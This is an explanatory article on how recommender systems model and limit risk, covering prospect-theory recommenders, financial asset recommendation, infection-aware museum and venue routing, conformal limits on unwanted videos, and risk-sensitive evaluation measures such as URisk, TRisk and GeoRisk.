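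Some of RARE's formulas have odd consequences, such as lowering an item's value when its ratings improve. RARE weights each outcome's probability separately, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory weights cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of at least 4 stars. The two methods give the same values for the headphones, but different ones when an item has several possible gains. With the 1992 parameters, a user who expects 2.5 stars gives the steady pair a prospect value of 0.41. If half the buyers had given it 5 stars instead of 4, RARE's formula would lower the value to 0.36, while the cumulative version would raise it to 0.42.

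In RARE, price also only sets how much the user stands to gain or lose, and isn't counted as a cost. With the same ratings and parameters, a $100 pair of headphones has about 57 times the prospect value of a $1 pair, so RARE favours the expensive pair if the ratings are good. The learned parameters can partly correct for this. *Modeling Reference-dependent Choices with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) instead learns reference points for prices and product attributes from purchase records, so it can account for a shopper who thinks a price is too high.

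### Does RARE learn attitudes to risk?

Ge and colleagues tested RARE on three categories of Amazon products and three other datasets. They ranked each user's most recent purchase against 100 random items the user had not bought. The table shows nDCG for the top ten. The four competing methods were two kinds of matrix factorization, a neural network and an economic model of how products complement each other. The last column shows RARE with the same k, α and β for every user.

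| Dataset | Best competing method | RARE | RARE with one value function for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Movies & TV | 19.43% | 20.68% | 6.27% |
| Amazon Electronics | 19.46% | 21.14% | 5.83% |
| Amazon Books | 29.52% | 30.81% | 6.69% |
| MovieLens 1M | 44.10% | 47.92% | 6.61% |
| Ciao | 29.75% | 31.96% | 13.49% |
| Epinions | 53.40% | 55.95% | 25.32% |

RARE was 4% to 9% better than the best alternative on every dataset. A random order would score about 4.5% in this test, so on Electronics, rating distributions and a shared value function predicted almost nothing, even with personal expectations and probability weights. Nearly all of RARE's accuracy there depends on having a separate value function for each user-item pair. Ge and colleagues instead interpret the drop in the last column as evidence that people judge gains and losses differently.

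Those parameters can also represent ordinary taste. If a user likes cameras, RARE can fit their camera purchases by raising k for that user and cameras, even if the user's attitude to risk is the same as everyone else's. On Electronics, RARE fits about 4.9 million parameters to 556,227 interactions. A better test, which Ge and colleagues did not report, would let k, α and β vary between users but not between items, and give the model a separate score for taste.

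The training data also contain little information about users' attitudes to risk. Someone who buys a camera instead of a randomly chosen blender has not turned down a safer or riskier camera. To infer the buyer's attitude, a model would need data on which similar products the buyer considered.

Ge and colleagues had no prices for MovieLens, Ciao or Epinions, so they set every price to the same number, which made a disappointing purchase cost the same whatever the item. The average item had only 2.1 interactions on Ciao and 3.1 on Epinions, far too few to estimate a distribution over five possible ratings. Even with plenty of ratings, their spread partly reflects disagreement between users, as it does in the portfolio methods. One-star ratings from people who dislike horror can therefore make a horror film look risky for a fan.

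RARE also does not account for how many ratings a distribution is based on. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) distinguishes risk aversion from *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. An ambiguity-averse shopper would trust 1,000 ratings more than ten with the same distribution. In an experiment with more than 200 people, reported in *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations* (2018), the average rating and the number of ratings influenced choices more than the variance did.

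### Ranking against a sample of items

The test's use of 100 random items is also a problem. Krichene and Rendle show in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* that such tests can put recommenders in the wrong order, even if researchers repeat them without limit. In one example, three recommenders each rank 10,000 items for five test cases, with one relevant item per case. Recommender A always ranks that item 100th, while Recommender C ranks it 2nd once and between 212th and 5,342nd in the other four cases.

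Only C gets a relevant item into the top ten, so its recall at 10 is 20% and A's is zero. If the test ranks the relevant item against only 99 random ones, on average just one of them ranks above A's item, which is therefore nearly always in the sample's top ten. A's recall rises to 100%, while C's rises to only 57%. The sample makes A look better, although its users would never see a relevant item in a list of ten.

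Krichene and Rendle also give a simple correction. If an item comes r-th in a sample with m random items, its estimated place among all n items is

1 + (n − 1)(r − 1)/m

Amazon Electronics had 16,286 items, so second place in RARE's test corresponds to about 164th place in the full catalogue, and tenth place to about 1,467th. The test therefore mostly measures whether a method can separate plausible items from implausible ones, but a shopper sees only the first few recommendations. When Krichene and Rendle compared real recommenders on MovieLens, the worst one got the best score when it was tested on a sample of items.

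RARE's lead may still be real. RARE led on all six datasets and at every list length from 5 to 20. But these results share the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Ge and colleagues' significance tests don't resolve this, because they account only for chance.

Predicting purchases more accurately also does not show that people regretted fewer of them. Ge and colleagues do not mention excluding purchases that the buyer later rated badly, so predicting a one-star purchase apparently counted as a success. An accurate model would recommend more risky products to someone who often buys them and regrets it.

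*Loss Aversion in Recommender Systems* (Paudel, Luck and Bernstein, 2018) tests a simpler method that treats every user as loss averse, and counts the disliked items it recommends. The method represents users and items as points and recommends the items nearest to each user. Training moves liked items closer to the user and disliked ones further away, where an item counts as disliked if the user rated it below their own average. On MovieLens 1M, disliked films fell from 3.1% to 2.8% of the top ten, or about one fewer in every 33 lists, while precision rose from 0.63 to 0.66.

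### The case for risk-seeking recommendation

Puthiya Parambath, Vijayakumar and Chawla (2019), in *Risk Aware Ranking for Top-k Recommendation*, argue that recommenders should seek risk. They describe most existing algorithms as risk neutral or risk averse. In their method, each item that a user has rated adds to a list's score according to its rating and its similarity s to the list. The similarity goes through the function

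g(s) = (1 − e^(−as))/a

When a is positive, g(s) has diminishing returns and the method is risk averse, while a negative a gives increasing returns and makes the method risk seeking. When a is 0, g(s) equals s.

Suppose a user gave 5 stars to both a space adventure and a musical, and each new film has a similarity of 1 to the old film of its own kind and 0 to the other. Leaving out the other terms in the score, a list with two space adventures gets 5 × g(2), and a mixed list gets 10 × g(1). The mixed list scores higher at a = 1 (6.3 against 4.3), but the two space adventures score higher at a = −1 (31.9 against 17.2). "Risk seeking" here means concentrating on one of the user's interests, much like the negative risk weight that Wang and Zhu found useful for people who want many relevant results.

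The risk-seeking version had the highest nDCG for lists of five when the test ranked only films the user had rated. It scored 0.935 on MovieLens, against 0.931 for the risk-neutral version and 0.930 for the risk-averse one. On Yahoo! Movies, it scored 0.973, against 0.963 for the other two. When the test included unrated films, Puthiya Parambath and colleagues report gains of more than 10%, but only marginal ones for short lists.

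These results support concentrated lists on those datasets. They don't show that users like risk, because nobody measured the users' attitudes or how often a whole list failed. A better argument for risky recommendations applies when people lose little by abandoning a bad one. If a song has an even chance of delighting a listener (worth 1) or being skipped after a few seconds (worth −0.1), its expected value is 0.45, which makes it a better choice than a safe song worth 0.4, even for a risk-neutral listener.

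### Measuring attitudes directly

Investment services often ask clients how much risk they will accept, but shops and streaming services usually have to infer this from behaviour. Recent experiments show what measuring users' attitudes to risk directly can add.

In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes to losses in representative surveys of 3,000 Americans. The survey software chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, to estimate their attitude quickly. About half of the respondents were *loss tolerant*, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. In one sample, 60% accepted a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12, compared with 28% of a group of students.

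This is a problem for recommenders that assume loss aversion. Most earlier evidence, including Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, comes from students. RARE keeps k below 1, so if α and β are equal, it treats every user as loss averse. If probabilities are not distorted, the divisive headphones become the better choice for anyone who weights losses less than about 1.14 times as heavily as gains, which would include all the loss-tolerant people.

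Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, used participants' measured attitudes to risk to personalize recommendations. The 296 participants first stated the smallest sure payment they would take instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. By this measure, 113 were risk averse, 65 risk neutral and 118 risk seeking. They then chose from ranked lists of ten lotteries, each with possible prizes of $0, $5 and $10. Schleef compares these lotteries with the rating distributions that online shoppers see.

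One algorithm ranked the lotteries by the participant's expected utility. The other also accounted for the cost to an imaginary platform that had to pay the prizes, so it ranked each lottery by its utility to the participant, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus its expected prize divided by $10. For example, a participant who would accept $2.50 instead of the gamble corresponds to the square-root utility function.

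| Lottery | Scaled utility | Expected prize | Platform's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain | 0.71 | $5.00 | 0.21 |
| Even chance of $5 or $10 | 0.85 | $7.50 | 0.10 |

To save the platform money, its algorithm takes advantage of the person's caution and puts the sure $5 first, although the other lottery never pays less. Participants chose lotteries with an expected prize $0.70 lower under this algorithm than under the one that served only them. They partly adapted, picking the top lottery about 20% of the time under the platform's algorithm, compared with more than 40% under the other.

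Participants could then pay to improve their chance of getting either algorithm in the last ten rounds. On average they paid for the better one, but the amount hardly depended on how much they stood to gain. Letting users choose between algorithms may therefore do little to protect them from a platform that knows their attitude to risk. Schleef did not compare personalized rankings with a ranking by expected prize alone, so the experiment does not show how much users gain from a recommender that fits their attitude.

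### Serving a bias or correcting it

Even if a recommender could measure a user's attitude to risk perfectly, it would still be unclear what it should do with that measurement. Disliking a bad purchase is a preference, and the user has to live with the result. Treating a 5% chance as if it were 11% looks more like a mistake. RARE learns both the dislike and the distorted probabilities from the same purchases, and uses both when it makes recommendations.

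Suppose 95% of buyers gave a third pair of headphones 5 stars and 5% gave it 1 star, for an average of 4.8. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and a user who expects 3.5 stars, its prospect value is 0.21, slightly below the steady pair's 0.23. If we keep the loss aversion but use the actual probabilities instead of the weighted ones, its value rises to 0.34, making it the better choice. A designer could therefore account for a user's dislike of losses without overweighting rare losses.

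That correction may lower the system's test scores. When Ge and colleagues replaced the weighting function with the actual probabilities, RARE's nDCG on Electronics fell from 21.14% to 18.96%, below the best competing method. Part of the drop may come from having fewer parameters, but if shoppers do exaggerate small risks, a model that weights those risks the same way will predict their purchases better. Past purchases therefore can't show whether the correction helps, and a platform would have to compare returns or later satisfaction instead.

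A shop that detected loss tolerance and responded with riskier products could make things worse for people who tend to have less money already. Chapman and colleagues found that loss-tolerant people were more likely to gamble and to have had a recent financial shock, and had fewer financial assets. These are correlations, and a shock may change how people feel about losses.

A recommender can sometimes change the risk a user faces without changing the user's attitude to it. In the model in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), risk-averse users stay with items like those they know, even after bad experiences, because they know less about the alternatives. The recommender tells them how good items are in general. A cautious person who learns that an unfamiliar film is widely liked may then try it.

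A recommendation can also change what a user experiences as a loss. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models people who use the recommended option as their reference point and feel a worse result more strongly than a better one. They may follow a recommendation they doubt to avoid regretting that they ignored it. A system that learns from the resulting purchase could then attribute the effect of its own recommendation to the user's attitude to risk.

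## What if the recommended item can lose money or do harm?

A recommendation can match a user's tastes and attitude to risk and still leave the user worse off. An investor may buy a recommended share they like, which then loses half its value, and a museum visitor may enjoy a recommended painting but catch a virus in the same room. Both recommendations count as successes under accuracy measures such as nDCG. To account for such harm, a recommender needs a separate measure of what happens after the user accepts a recommendation.

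### Why investors' purchases make a poor guide

FAR-Trans is a public dataset from a retail brokerage, with 388,049 transactions by 29,090 customers between January 2018 and November 2022. The customers traded 321 assets, but 12 accounted for more than half of all transactions. A recommender that predicts purchases well will mostly suggest the same few popular assets. Their prices tend to rise and fall together, so a customer who buys several gets little diversification.

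Unno, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *One Basket, Many Experts*, measure both sides of this problem. For relevance, they compare each list of ten assets with what customers bought over the following six months. For performance, they treat the ten assets as an equally weighted portfolio and calculate its *Sharpe ratio*:

Sharpe ratio = average return / standard deviation of returns

A portfolio that returns 10% a year with a standard deviation (or *volatility*) of 20% has a ratio of 0.5, and one that returns 8% with a volatility of 10% has a ratio of 0.8. (The full definition first subtracts the return on a risk-free investment, which the study sets to zero.)

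The tests covered 92 exchange-listed shares. A list of the most popular ones had an nDCG of 0.444 and a Sharpe ratio of 1.315. A model that predicted returns had a better Sharpe ratio, 2.332, but its nDCG was only 0.088, so customers rarely bought what it would have recommended.

### Replacing a few popular shares

A compromise is to recommend what successful customers buy. This method, *expert following*, takes the 5% of customers with the highest recent returns and gives each asset a score:

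score = Σ (expert's return × number of times the expert bought the asset), summed over the experts

Experts are ordinary retail investors too, so their favourites overlap with what other customers buy. But those favourites are also mostly popular shares that move together. Unno and colleagues therefore keep the top of the expert list and replace the last m assets:

1. Keep the 10 − m assets with the highest expert scores.
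2. For every other asset, calculate the average correlation of its daily returns with those of the assets already in the list, using the past 180 days.
3. Add the asset with the lowest average correlation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has ten assets.

| Assets replaced | nDCG | Customers who bought at least one listed asset | Six-month return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.391 | 73% | 24% | 1.79 |
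| 2 | 0.377 | 70% | 27% | 2.06 |
| 4 | 0.362 | 67% | 26% | 2.12 |
| 9 | 0.160 | 28% | 24% | 2.58 |

Replacing two assets raised the Sharpe ratio by 15% and lowered nDCG by about 4%. The loss of relevance may be smaller in practice, because customers made these purchases without seeing the list and had little reason to think of the obscure shares on it.

The higher Sharpe ratio did not come from lower risk, however. For ten equally volatile assets, each with volatility σ, and an average correlation of ρ, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

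σ × √(1/10 + (9/10) × ρ)

Replacing four assets lowered the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.17, which by itself would have reduced portfolio volatility by 11%. But the new shares were individually more volatile, so portfolio volatility stayed at about 22%. The average annual return rose from 43% to 50%.

Most of the improvement came from moving away from popular shares, rather than from choosing shares by correlation. Filling the four places at random gave an average Sharpe ratio of 2.03, achieving almost three-quarters of the full improvement. Filling them with the least volatile shares gave only about 1.88, because those shares were mostly in large companies and moved with the rest of the list.

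The high returns may partly reflect which shares the study included. Unno and colleagues kept only shares with prices in public data feeds and dropped any whose price had not changed for 30 days. This removed shares that look uncorrelated only because nobody trades them, but it may also have removed companies that failed. Small, obscure companies are more likely to fail, so the replacements could be riskier than they appear.

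### Trading costs and bad years

Obscure shares also cost more to trade, since a large order moves the price. Unno and colleagues estimate the cost of each purchase or sale as

0.1% + 1% × √(size of the order / average daily trading in the share)

A customer who invests €100,000 puts €10,000 into each share. Median daily trading in the dataset was about €22,000 for the experts' favourites and €315 for the replacements. Each trade therefore costs about 0.8% for a typical favourite and 5.7% for a typical replacement.

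After costs, a €100,000 portfolio with two replacements had a Sharpe ratio of 1.64, against 1.56 for the original expert list, so trading costs removed about 70% of the improvement. At €300,000, the portfolio with replacements had a lower ratio than the original list, 1.37 against 1.43. These thresholds are rough. The trading figures cover only one broker's customers, which probably exaggerates the cost of buying shares on a large exchange. But the method gives everyone the same list, and thousands of customers buying the same obscure shares would push up the price for one another.

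The improvement also depended on the period. The main results average ten test runs that start two weeks apart, but each recommendation is judged over six months, so the runs share most of their data. Over six separate half-years, replacing four assets raised the Sharpe ratio in four periods and lowered it in the rebound of late 2020 and the falling market of early 2022. The average gain was 0.15, too small to distinguish from chance with six periods. Relevance fell in all six. The gain from replacing four assets also almost disappeared when experts were defined as the top 10% of customers instead of the top 5%. A broker can therefore be fairly sure that replacing assets will reduce relevance, but not that it will improve the Sharpe ratio.

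### Building portfolio risk into the score

Instead of editing a finished list, Chung, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Mean-Variance Efficient Collaborative Filtering for Stock Recommendation*, change what the recommender learns to predict. Matrix factorization normally tries to predict 1 for each stock an investor holds and 0 for the others. Their method adds a penalty based on the mean-variance objective, which in effect mixes each 1 or 0 with a second rating:

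mean-variance rating = (μ/γ − ½ × average covariance with current holdings) / σ²

Here μ is the stock's expected return, σ² is its variance and γ is the investor's risk aversion. Suppose γ is 3 and two stocks both have an expected return of 10% and a variance of 0.04. If the first has an average covariance of 0.03 with the investor's holdings and the second has none, their ratings are 0.46 and 0.83. An investor who already owns several oil companies would therefore see fewer oil companies recommended, even if similar investors own them.

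A weight λ sets how much the second rating counts. Chung and colleagues tested the method on the yearly holdings of US mutual funds and other institutions from 2001 to 2020. They compared each portfolio's Sharpe ratio before and after adding 20 recommended stocks. The table gives averages over several levels of risk aversion.

| Weight λ | Recall at 20 | Portfolios with a higher Sharpe ratio | Average change in Sharpe ratio |
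|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 71% | +0.012 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 83% | +0.018 |
| 10 | 0.606 | 99% | +0.059 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced recall by less than 1%, while raising it from 1 to 10 reduced recall by another 13%. At λ = 10, the improvement came mainly from lower volatility, unlike in the brokerage study. But these figures appear to use the same past returns that the method used to estimate risk, so they show what it could achieve if the future resembled the past.

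Unno and colleagues also ran this method on FAR-Trans. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.05, almost the same as with two replacements in the expert list, but its nDCG was 0.206, compared with 0.377 for the two replacements. The test put the older method at a disadvantage. FAR-Trans had too little price history for the original five-year estimates, so they used 30 days of returns to estimate covariances for more than 4,000 pairs of shares. They also ran it only at λ = 10, the setting at which it loses the most relevance.

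### Using an investor's risk profile

Chung and colleagues give every investor in a test the same risk aversion. In *Large-scale Recommendation for Portfolio Optimization*, Swezey (2021) and Bruno Charron estimate it separately for each customer of an online broker. For each day, their method calculates the volatility of the customer's portfolio and finds the ideal portfolio with the same volatility. It then calculates the level of risk aversion that would lead an investor to choose that ideal portfolio, and averages these daily estimates over time.

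The recommender selects stocks that people with similar holdings own. It then calculates how adding each one would change the customer's portfolio and ranks the stocks by the mean-variance objective, using the customer's risk aversion as the weight on variance. The more cautious the customer, the more the ranking favors stocks that reduce the portfolio's volatility over stocks with higher expected returns.

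Like RARE, this method can treat a user's mistake as a preference. Someone who put all their savings into two technology companies, without realizing how far the shares could fall, would get more risky recommendations.

In a small test, three experts from a brokerage firm each looked at 20 real portfolios and chose the best of four recommendation lists for each. They preferred the combined method in 26 of 60 cases, ordinary collaborative filtering in 21, ranking by portfolio risk and return alone in 7, and random stocks in 6. The combined method was significantly better than random stocks, but not significantly better than collaborative filtering. Swezey and Charron assigned the levels of risk aversion at random for this test, so the results do not show whether their estimates match what customers want.

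### Infection risk in museums and cities

A small investor's purchase barely changes the risk of a large company's shares, whereas each visitor a recommender sends to a room makes it more crowded for the others.

In *Playing It Safe*, Dunkel, Hermoso and Ilarri designed a recommender for the Museum of Modern Art in New York that takes visitors' risk of infection into account. It predicts which works a visitor will like from a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts about the collection. A contagion model uses visitors' movements and the number of people in each room to estimate the risk of catching a virus. A reward function combines the two scores to decide where the visitor should go next.

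When a system subtracts infection risk from relevance, its recommendation depends on how it scales the two, because they have different units. Suppose room A has a relevance of 0.9 and an infection risk of 2%, and room B has a relevance of 0.8 and a risk of 0.5%. Subtracting the raw risk gives 0.88 for A and 0.795 for B, so the system recommends A. If it first rescales risk to run from 0 for the safest room (here B) to 1 for the most dangerous (here A), A gets −0.1 and B gets 0.8, so it recommends B.

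Dunkel and colleagues simulated both the visitors and the virus to compare several reward functions, rescaling methods and risk thresholds. The recommender significantly reduced visitors' exposure to the virus while keeping its suggestions satisfactorily relevant. The choice of strategy and threshold also affected how efficiently people moved around the museum, since avoiding a crowd can mean a longer walk. Because these results come from simulations, the reduction in exposure depends on the contagion model and on whether real visitors would skip a famous painting because the room is full.

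If many people ask for advice at once, sending each of them to the safest place can make it unsafe. Yanin and Papagelis (2023), in *Optimal Risk-aware POI Recommendations during Epidemics*, studied this problem for shops, restaurants and other places in three Canadian cities. They measure risk by the number of pairs of people who share a small area. If n people are there, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

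Suppose one small café has two customers, another has three, and ten people ask where to go. Sending all ten to the emptier café creates 65 new pairs of customers in the same café. Sending five to each creates 45, although some people go to a café that looked slightly more crowded when they asked.

Yanin and Papagelis group requests that arrive close together and choose the recommendations jointly to minimize total risk. Compared with sending each person to the safest place nearby, this lowered their measure of added risk by 99.9% in Toronto, 72% in Montreal and 62% in Calgary. These figures are based on contacts, not infections, and on everyone following the recommendations. The study treats all restaurants within the requested distance as equally good and doesn't measure how much people liked them, so the reduction in risk appears to involve no loss in recommendation quality. A museum recommender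 can't treat paintings as interchangeable in this way, because a visitor who came for one may not accept another.

### Limiting unwanted videos

What counts as a bad video depends on who is watching. Many platforms let users press a button such as "Not interested", and *conformal risk control* turns these responses into a limit on how many unwanted items the system recommends. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* applies it to short videos. The risk of a list is the share of its items that the user flags:

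R = flagged items in the list / all items in the list

The system also gives every candidate a safety score, such as the predicted probability that the user will not flag it. It removes candidates that score below a threshold t and recommends the best of the rest. To set the threshold, the platform uses *calibration data*, which it keeps separate from the data that trained the model. For each possible t, it calculates R̂(t), the average risk across n calibration users, and then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

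(n/(n + 1)) × R̂(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest average share of unwanted items that the platform will accept. The expected share for a new user is then at most α, however inaccurate the model's predictions are. A worse model only means that the system has to remove more good items to stay within the limit.

This works because the term 1/(n + 1) adds one imaginary user whose entire list is unwanted, the worst possible case. If the average is at most α with that user included, it will still be at most α when a real new user replaces the imaginary one. With 999 calibration users and α = 1%, the average risk in the calibration data can be at most about 0.9%. With 99 users, it has to be zero, because the imaginary user alone brings the average to 1%.

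This reasoning assumes that new users resemble the calibration users, so the platform has to recalibrate as people and videos change. It also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the risk, which is not always true. If a list of 20 videos contains one unwanted video, the risk is 5%. If a stricter filter removes ten good videos and keeps the unwanted one, the risk rises to 10%. The usual fix is to assign each threshold the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the filter more cautious.

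### What the filter did to recommendations

The researchers used KuaiRand, a dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou covering one month in 2022. About 29% of users in the sample flagged any video, and the researchers kept only those users. Among them, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. People watched flagged videos for about as long as other videos, so a recommender that maximizes viewing time would not learn to avoid them. The platform also showed about 8% of users videos they had already flagged.

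The tests used lists of 20 videos for 5,657 users. The filter kept unwanted videos within the chosen limit for all four prediction models, but removing videos left users with short lists and sharply lowered nDCG as the limit became stricter. The system could eliminate unwanted videos completely only by removing every video.

The researchers therefore tried replacing the removed videos with ones the user had watched before and not flagged. This kept nDCG higher than removal alone did, but recall fell under both methods because the filter also discarded new videos the user would have liked. The measured effect on nDCG is uncertain because the test assumed people would watch a repeated video for as long as they had the first time.

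Videos a user has been shown before are not always safe either, because some users skipped a video the first time and flagged it the second. When the system allowed any unflagged video as a replacement, the share of unwanted videos exceeded the limit. Requiring that the user had watched at least part of the replacement video kept the share within the limit. A stricter requirement, such as having watched the whole video, left fewer replacements and shorter lists.

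Two of the four models learned from both flags and positive responses, but they needed more replacements than the two that ignored flags. The researchers suggest that flags were too rare to learn from reliably. Flags were still useful for setting the threshold, which requires only an average across users, not a prediction for each one.

*From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations*, an announcement of new journal articles, describes a follow-up that also tested the method on music. The method again reduced unwanted items by a controllable amount.

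The limit does not protect every user equally. If α is 1%, the system can meet it by giving 90% of users no unwanted videos and the other 10% lists in which one video in ten is unwanted. Users who flag many videos also raise the shared threshold, so people who seldom flag lose more videos than the limit would require for them alone. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, found that coordinated flagging by 1% of users could lower nDCG for everyone else by up to 20%, and that a separate threshold for each user reduced this effect. But setting separate thresholds requires enough flags from each user, and most users provide very few.

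### Limiting unhealthy content over time

A "Not interested" button also misses content that people enjoy but that is bad for them. Someone may watch every video about extreme dieting to the end and never press the button. To limit the harm, a platform needs a health score that does not depend on what the user likes. It also has to add up exposure over time, because videos that may do little damage individually could do a lot when someone watches hundreds of them.

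*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how Singh and colleagues approached this problem in 2020. They trained a recommender to get as much positive feedback as possible while limiting the CVaR of users' cumulative exposure to health risk. In symbols, the problem is

maximize E[total positive feedback], subject to CVaR(total health risk) ≤ β

where β is the limit. CVaR here covers the sequences of recommendations with the most unhealthy content. Healthy recommendations for most users therefore can't make up for very unhealthy ones for a few, as they could under the Kuaishou limit on average risk.

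The recommender learns by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying sequences of actions and adjusting its policy according to their total reward. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) developed algorithms for constraints of this kind and tested them on a personalized advertising system. The basic version repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for many sequences of recommendations and record the total reward and total harm of each.
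2. Estimate CVaR from the sequences with the most harm.
3. Increase the penalty on harm if CVaR is above the limit, and reduce it if CVaR is below.
4. Adjust the policy to increase the average reward minus the penalty times CVaR.

The penalty adjusts automatically, so the designer sets a limit on harm instead of guessing how much positive feedback a unit of health is worth. But the CVaR estimate again depends on only a few cases. The policy may also exceed the limit during training, so a platform would need to train it in a simulation or on past data before using it to recommend items to people.

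## How can an evaluation show that risk has fallen?

A recommender designed to reduce risk may fail to do so, and comparing average scores can miss the failure. Ekstrand and colleagues give an example in which they compared two pairs of search systems query by query. In the first pair, the averages differed by only 0.003 and no query changed by more than 0.04, yet the difference was statistically significant. Users would probably not notice changes that small. In the second pair, the averages differed by 0.06, which was not significant, but some queries lost about 0.5, which could ruin a search.

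Search researchers have developed measures that count such losses directly. Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012) observed in *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization* that methods that improve average results often make results worse for many queries. They trained rankers on an objective that also accounts for these losses, which significantly reduced the worst failures and kept average quality close to that of the best existing models. In 2013 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a regular evaluation of search systems, adopted the objective as a measure and named it URisk.

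### URisk: losses count more than gains

URisk compares a new system with a baseline on the same N users or queries:

URisk = (1/N) × [Σ gains − (1 + α) × Σ losses]

A gain is the amount by which the new system's score exceeds the baseline's, and a loss is the amount by which it falls short. At α = 0, URisk is the average change in score. A larger α gives losses more weight. (The formula in Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, subtracts losses that are already negative, which would reward them. The definition in words has the right sign.)

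Suppose 60 users gain 0.05 and 40 lose 0.05. The average rises by (3 − 2)/100 = 0.01. At α = 1, URisk is (3 − 4)/100 = −0.01, so the new system counts as a risk. URisk is zero at α = 0.5, and below that value the system no longer counts as a risk.

The formula can also be written as the average change minus α times the average loss, where the average loss is the sum of all losses divided by N. These two averages are enough to calculate URisk for any α. For example, NIST's *Web Track results* include an entry from the University of Glasgow that raised nDCG for the top 20 results by 0.064 on average. Its URisk was 0.010 at α = 1 and −0.207 at α = 5. The average loss was therefore 0.054, and URisk fell to zero at α = 0.064/0.054, or about 1.2. Across the six quality measures in the results, this break-even value ranged from 0.8 to 2.7.

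Researchers have not agreed on a value of α. In *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, Benham, Moffat and Culpepper found settings from 1 to 20 in a sample of ten papers. They suggest α = 1 as a reference point because Tversky and Kahneman found that people weigh losses of money about twice as heavily as gains. They add that only user studies could show whether this applies to search results. They also warn that losses count double at α = 1, not at α = 2, and that a high URisk is good despite the name.

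URisk measures the risk of switching systems, which is different from the risk that a system serves someone badly. Recommender X gives eight users in ten a satisfaction of 0.8 and the other two 0.1, while recommender Y gives everyone 0.6.

| Change | URisk at α = 0 | URisk at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From X to Y | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| From Y to X | 0.06 | −0.04 |

By URisk at α = 1, a platform should keep whichever system it already has. Switching to Y even scores as riskier than switching away from it, because eight people would notice a decline, although Y serves the worst-off users far better. A platform that wants to protect its worst-served users therefore also needs a measure of the tail, such as CVaR.

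The choice of baseline matters even more when researchers compare several systems. In *Tackling Biased Baselines in the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*, Dinçer, Ounis and Macdonald calculated URisk for eight leading entries in a 2012 TREC evaluation. With a standard search engine as the baseline and α = 10, the entry with the highest average score came fourth and the runner-up came first. When they used another entry as the baseline, the two swapped places. The new baseline ran on the same search software as the top scorer and tended to succeed and fail on the same queries, so the top scorer seldom fell far below it.

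Dinçer, Ounis and Macdonald suggest comparing each system's score on each query with the average or the best score across all systems. A platform replacing its own recommender has less need of these baselines, because its users will compare the new recommender with the old one.

### TRisk and GeoRisk

*TRisk* tests whether a URisk value could be due to chance in the selection of users or queries. It divides URisk by its standard error:

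TRisk = URisk / SE(URisk)

*Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* introduced the measure and showed that it is a linear transformation of the paired t-test statistic. A value below −2 indicates significant risk, and one above 2 significant benefit. The same method can identify individual queries that cause significant risk, so that a learning algorithm can concentrate on them.

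In the example with 100 users, the standard error of URisk at α = 1 is 0.0074, so TRisk is −1.35 and the risk is not statistically significant. With the same proportions of gains and losses, TRisk would reach −2 with about 220 users. Search evaluations often have far fewer queries than that. Benham and colleagues calculated TRisk at α = 1 for eight leading entries in the 2012 evaluation, which had 50 queries, and every value was between −2 and 2. On a platform with millions of users, even a trivial loss will be statistically significant.

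*GeoRisk* combines risk with average quality and compares each system with several others instead of one baseline. Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis (2016), in *Risk-sensitive evaluation and learning to rank using multiple baselines*, based it on the chi-square test:

1. Put every system's score for every query in a table. The expected score in each cell is the system's total times the query's total, divided by the grand total.
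2. Subtract the expected score from the actual one and divide by the square root of the expected score.
3. Add up the results for one system, multiplying the negative ones by 1 + α. The sum is called ZRisk.
4. Combine ZRisk with the system's average score:

GeoRisk = √(average score × Φ(ZRisk/c))

Here c is the number of queries and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns ZRisk/c into a number between 0 and 1. Higher values are better.

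If X and Y are the only systems in the table, X's expected score is 0.73 for each happy user and 0.37 for each unhappy one. Its actual scores are 0.8 and 0.1, so it falls well short for the unhappy users. At α = 1, X still has the higher GeoRisk, 0.548 against 0.539 for Y, because its higher average outweighs its unevenness. Above an α of about 2.3, Y has the higher GeoRisk, and at α = 5 the values are 0.460 for X and 0.479 for Y. These values would also change if a third system were added to the table, so GeoRisk figures from different studies are not comparable.

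Recommender researchers have begun to use these measures. Rodrigues, de Sousa and Gonçalves describe RiskLoss, a training objective for neural networks, in *A New Risk-Sensitive Deep Learning Optimization Function for Ranking Tasks*. Neural networks need a smooth objective to train on, and the standard risk measures are not smooth, so RiskLoss uses a smooth substitute. Its baselines are versions of the same network with random parts switched off. The researchers call themselves pioneers of risk-sensitive optimization in recommenders, but this is true at most for this family of measures, since Wang had applied mean-variance analysis to collaborative filtering in 2009.

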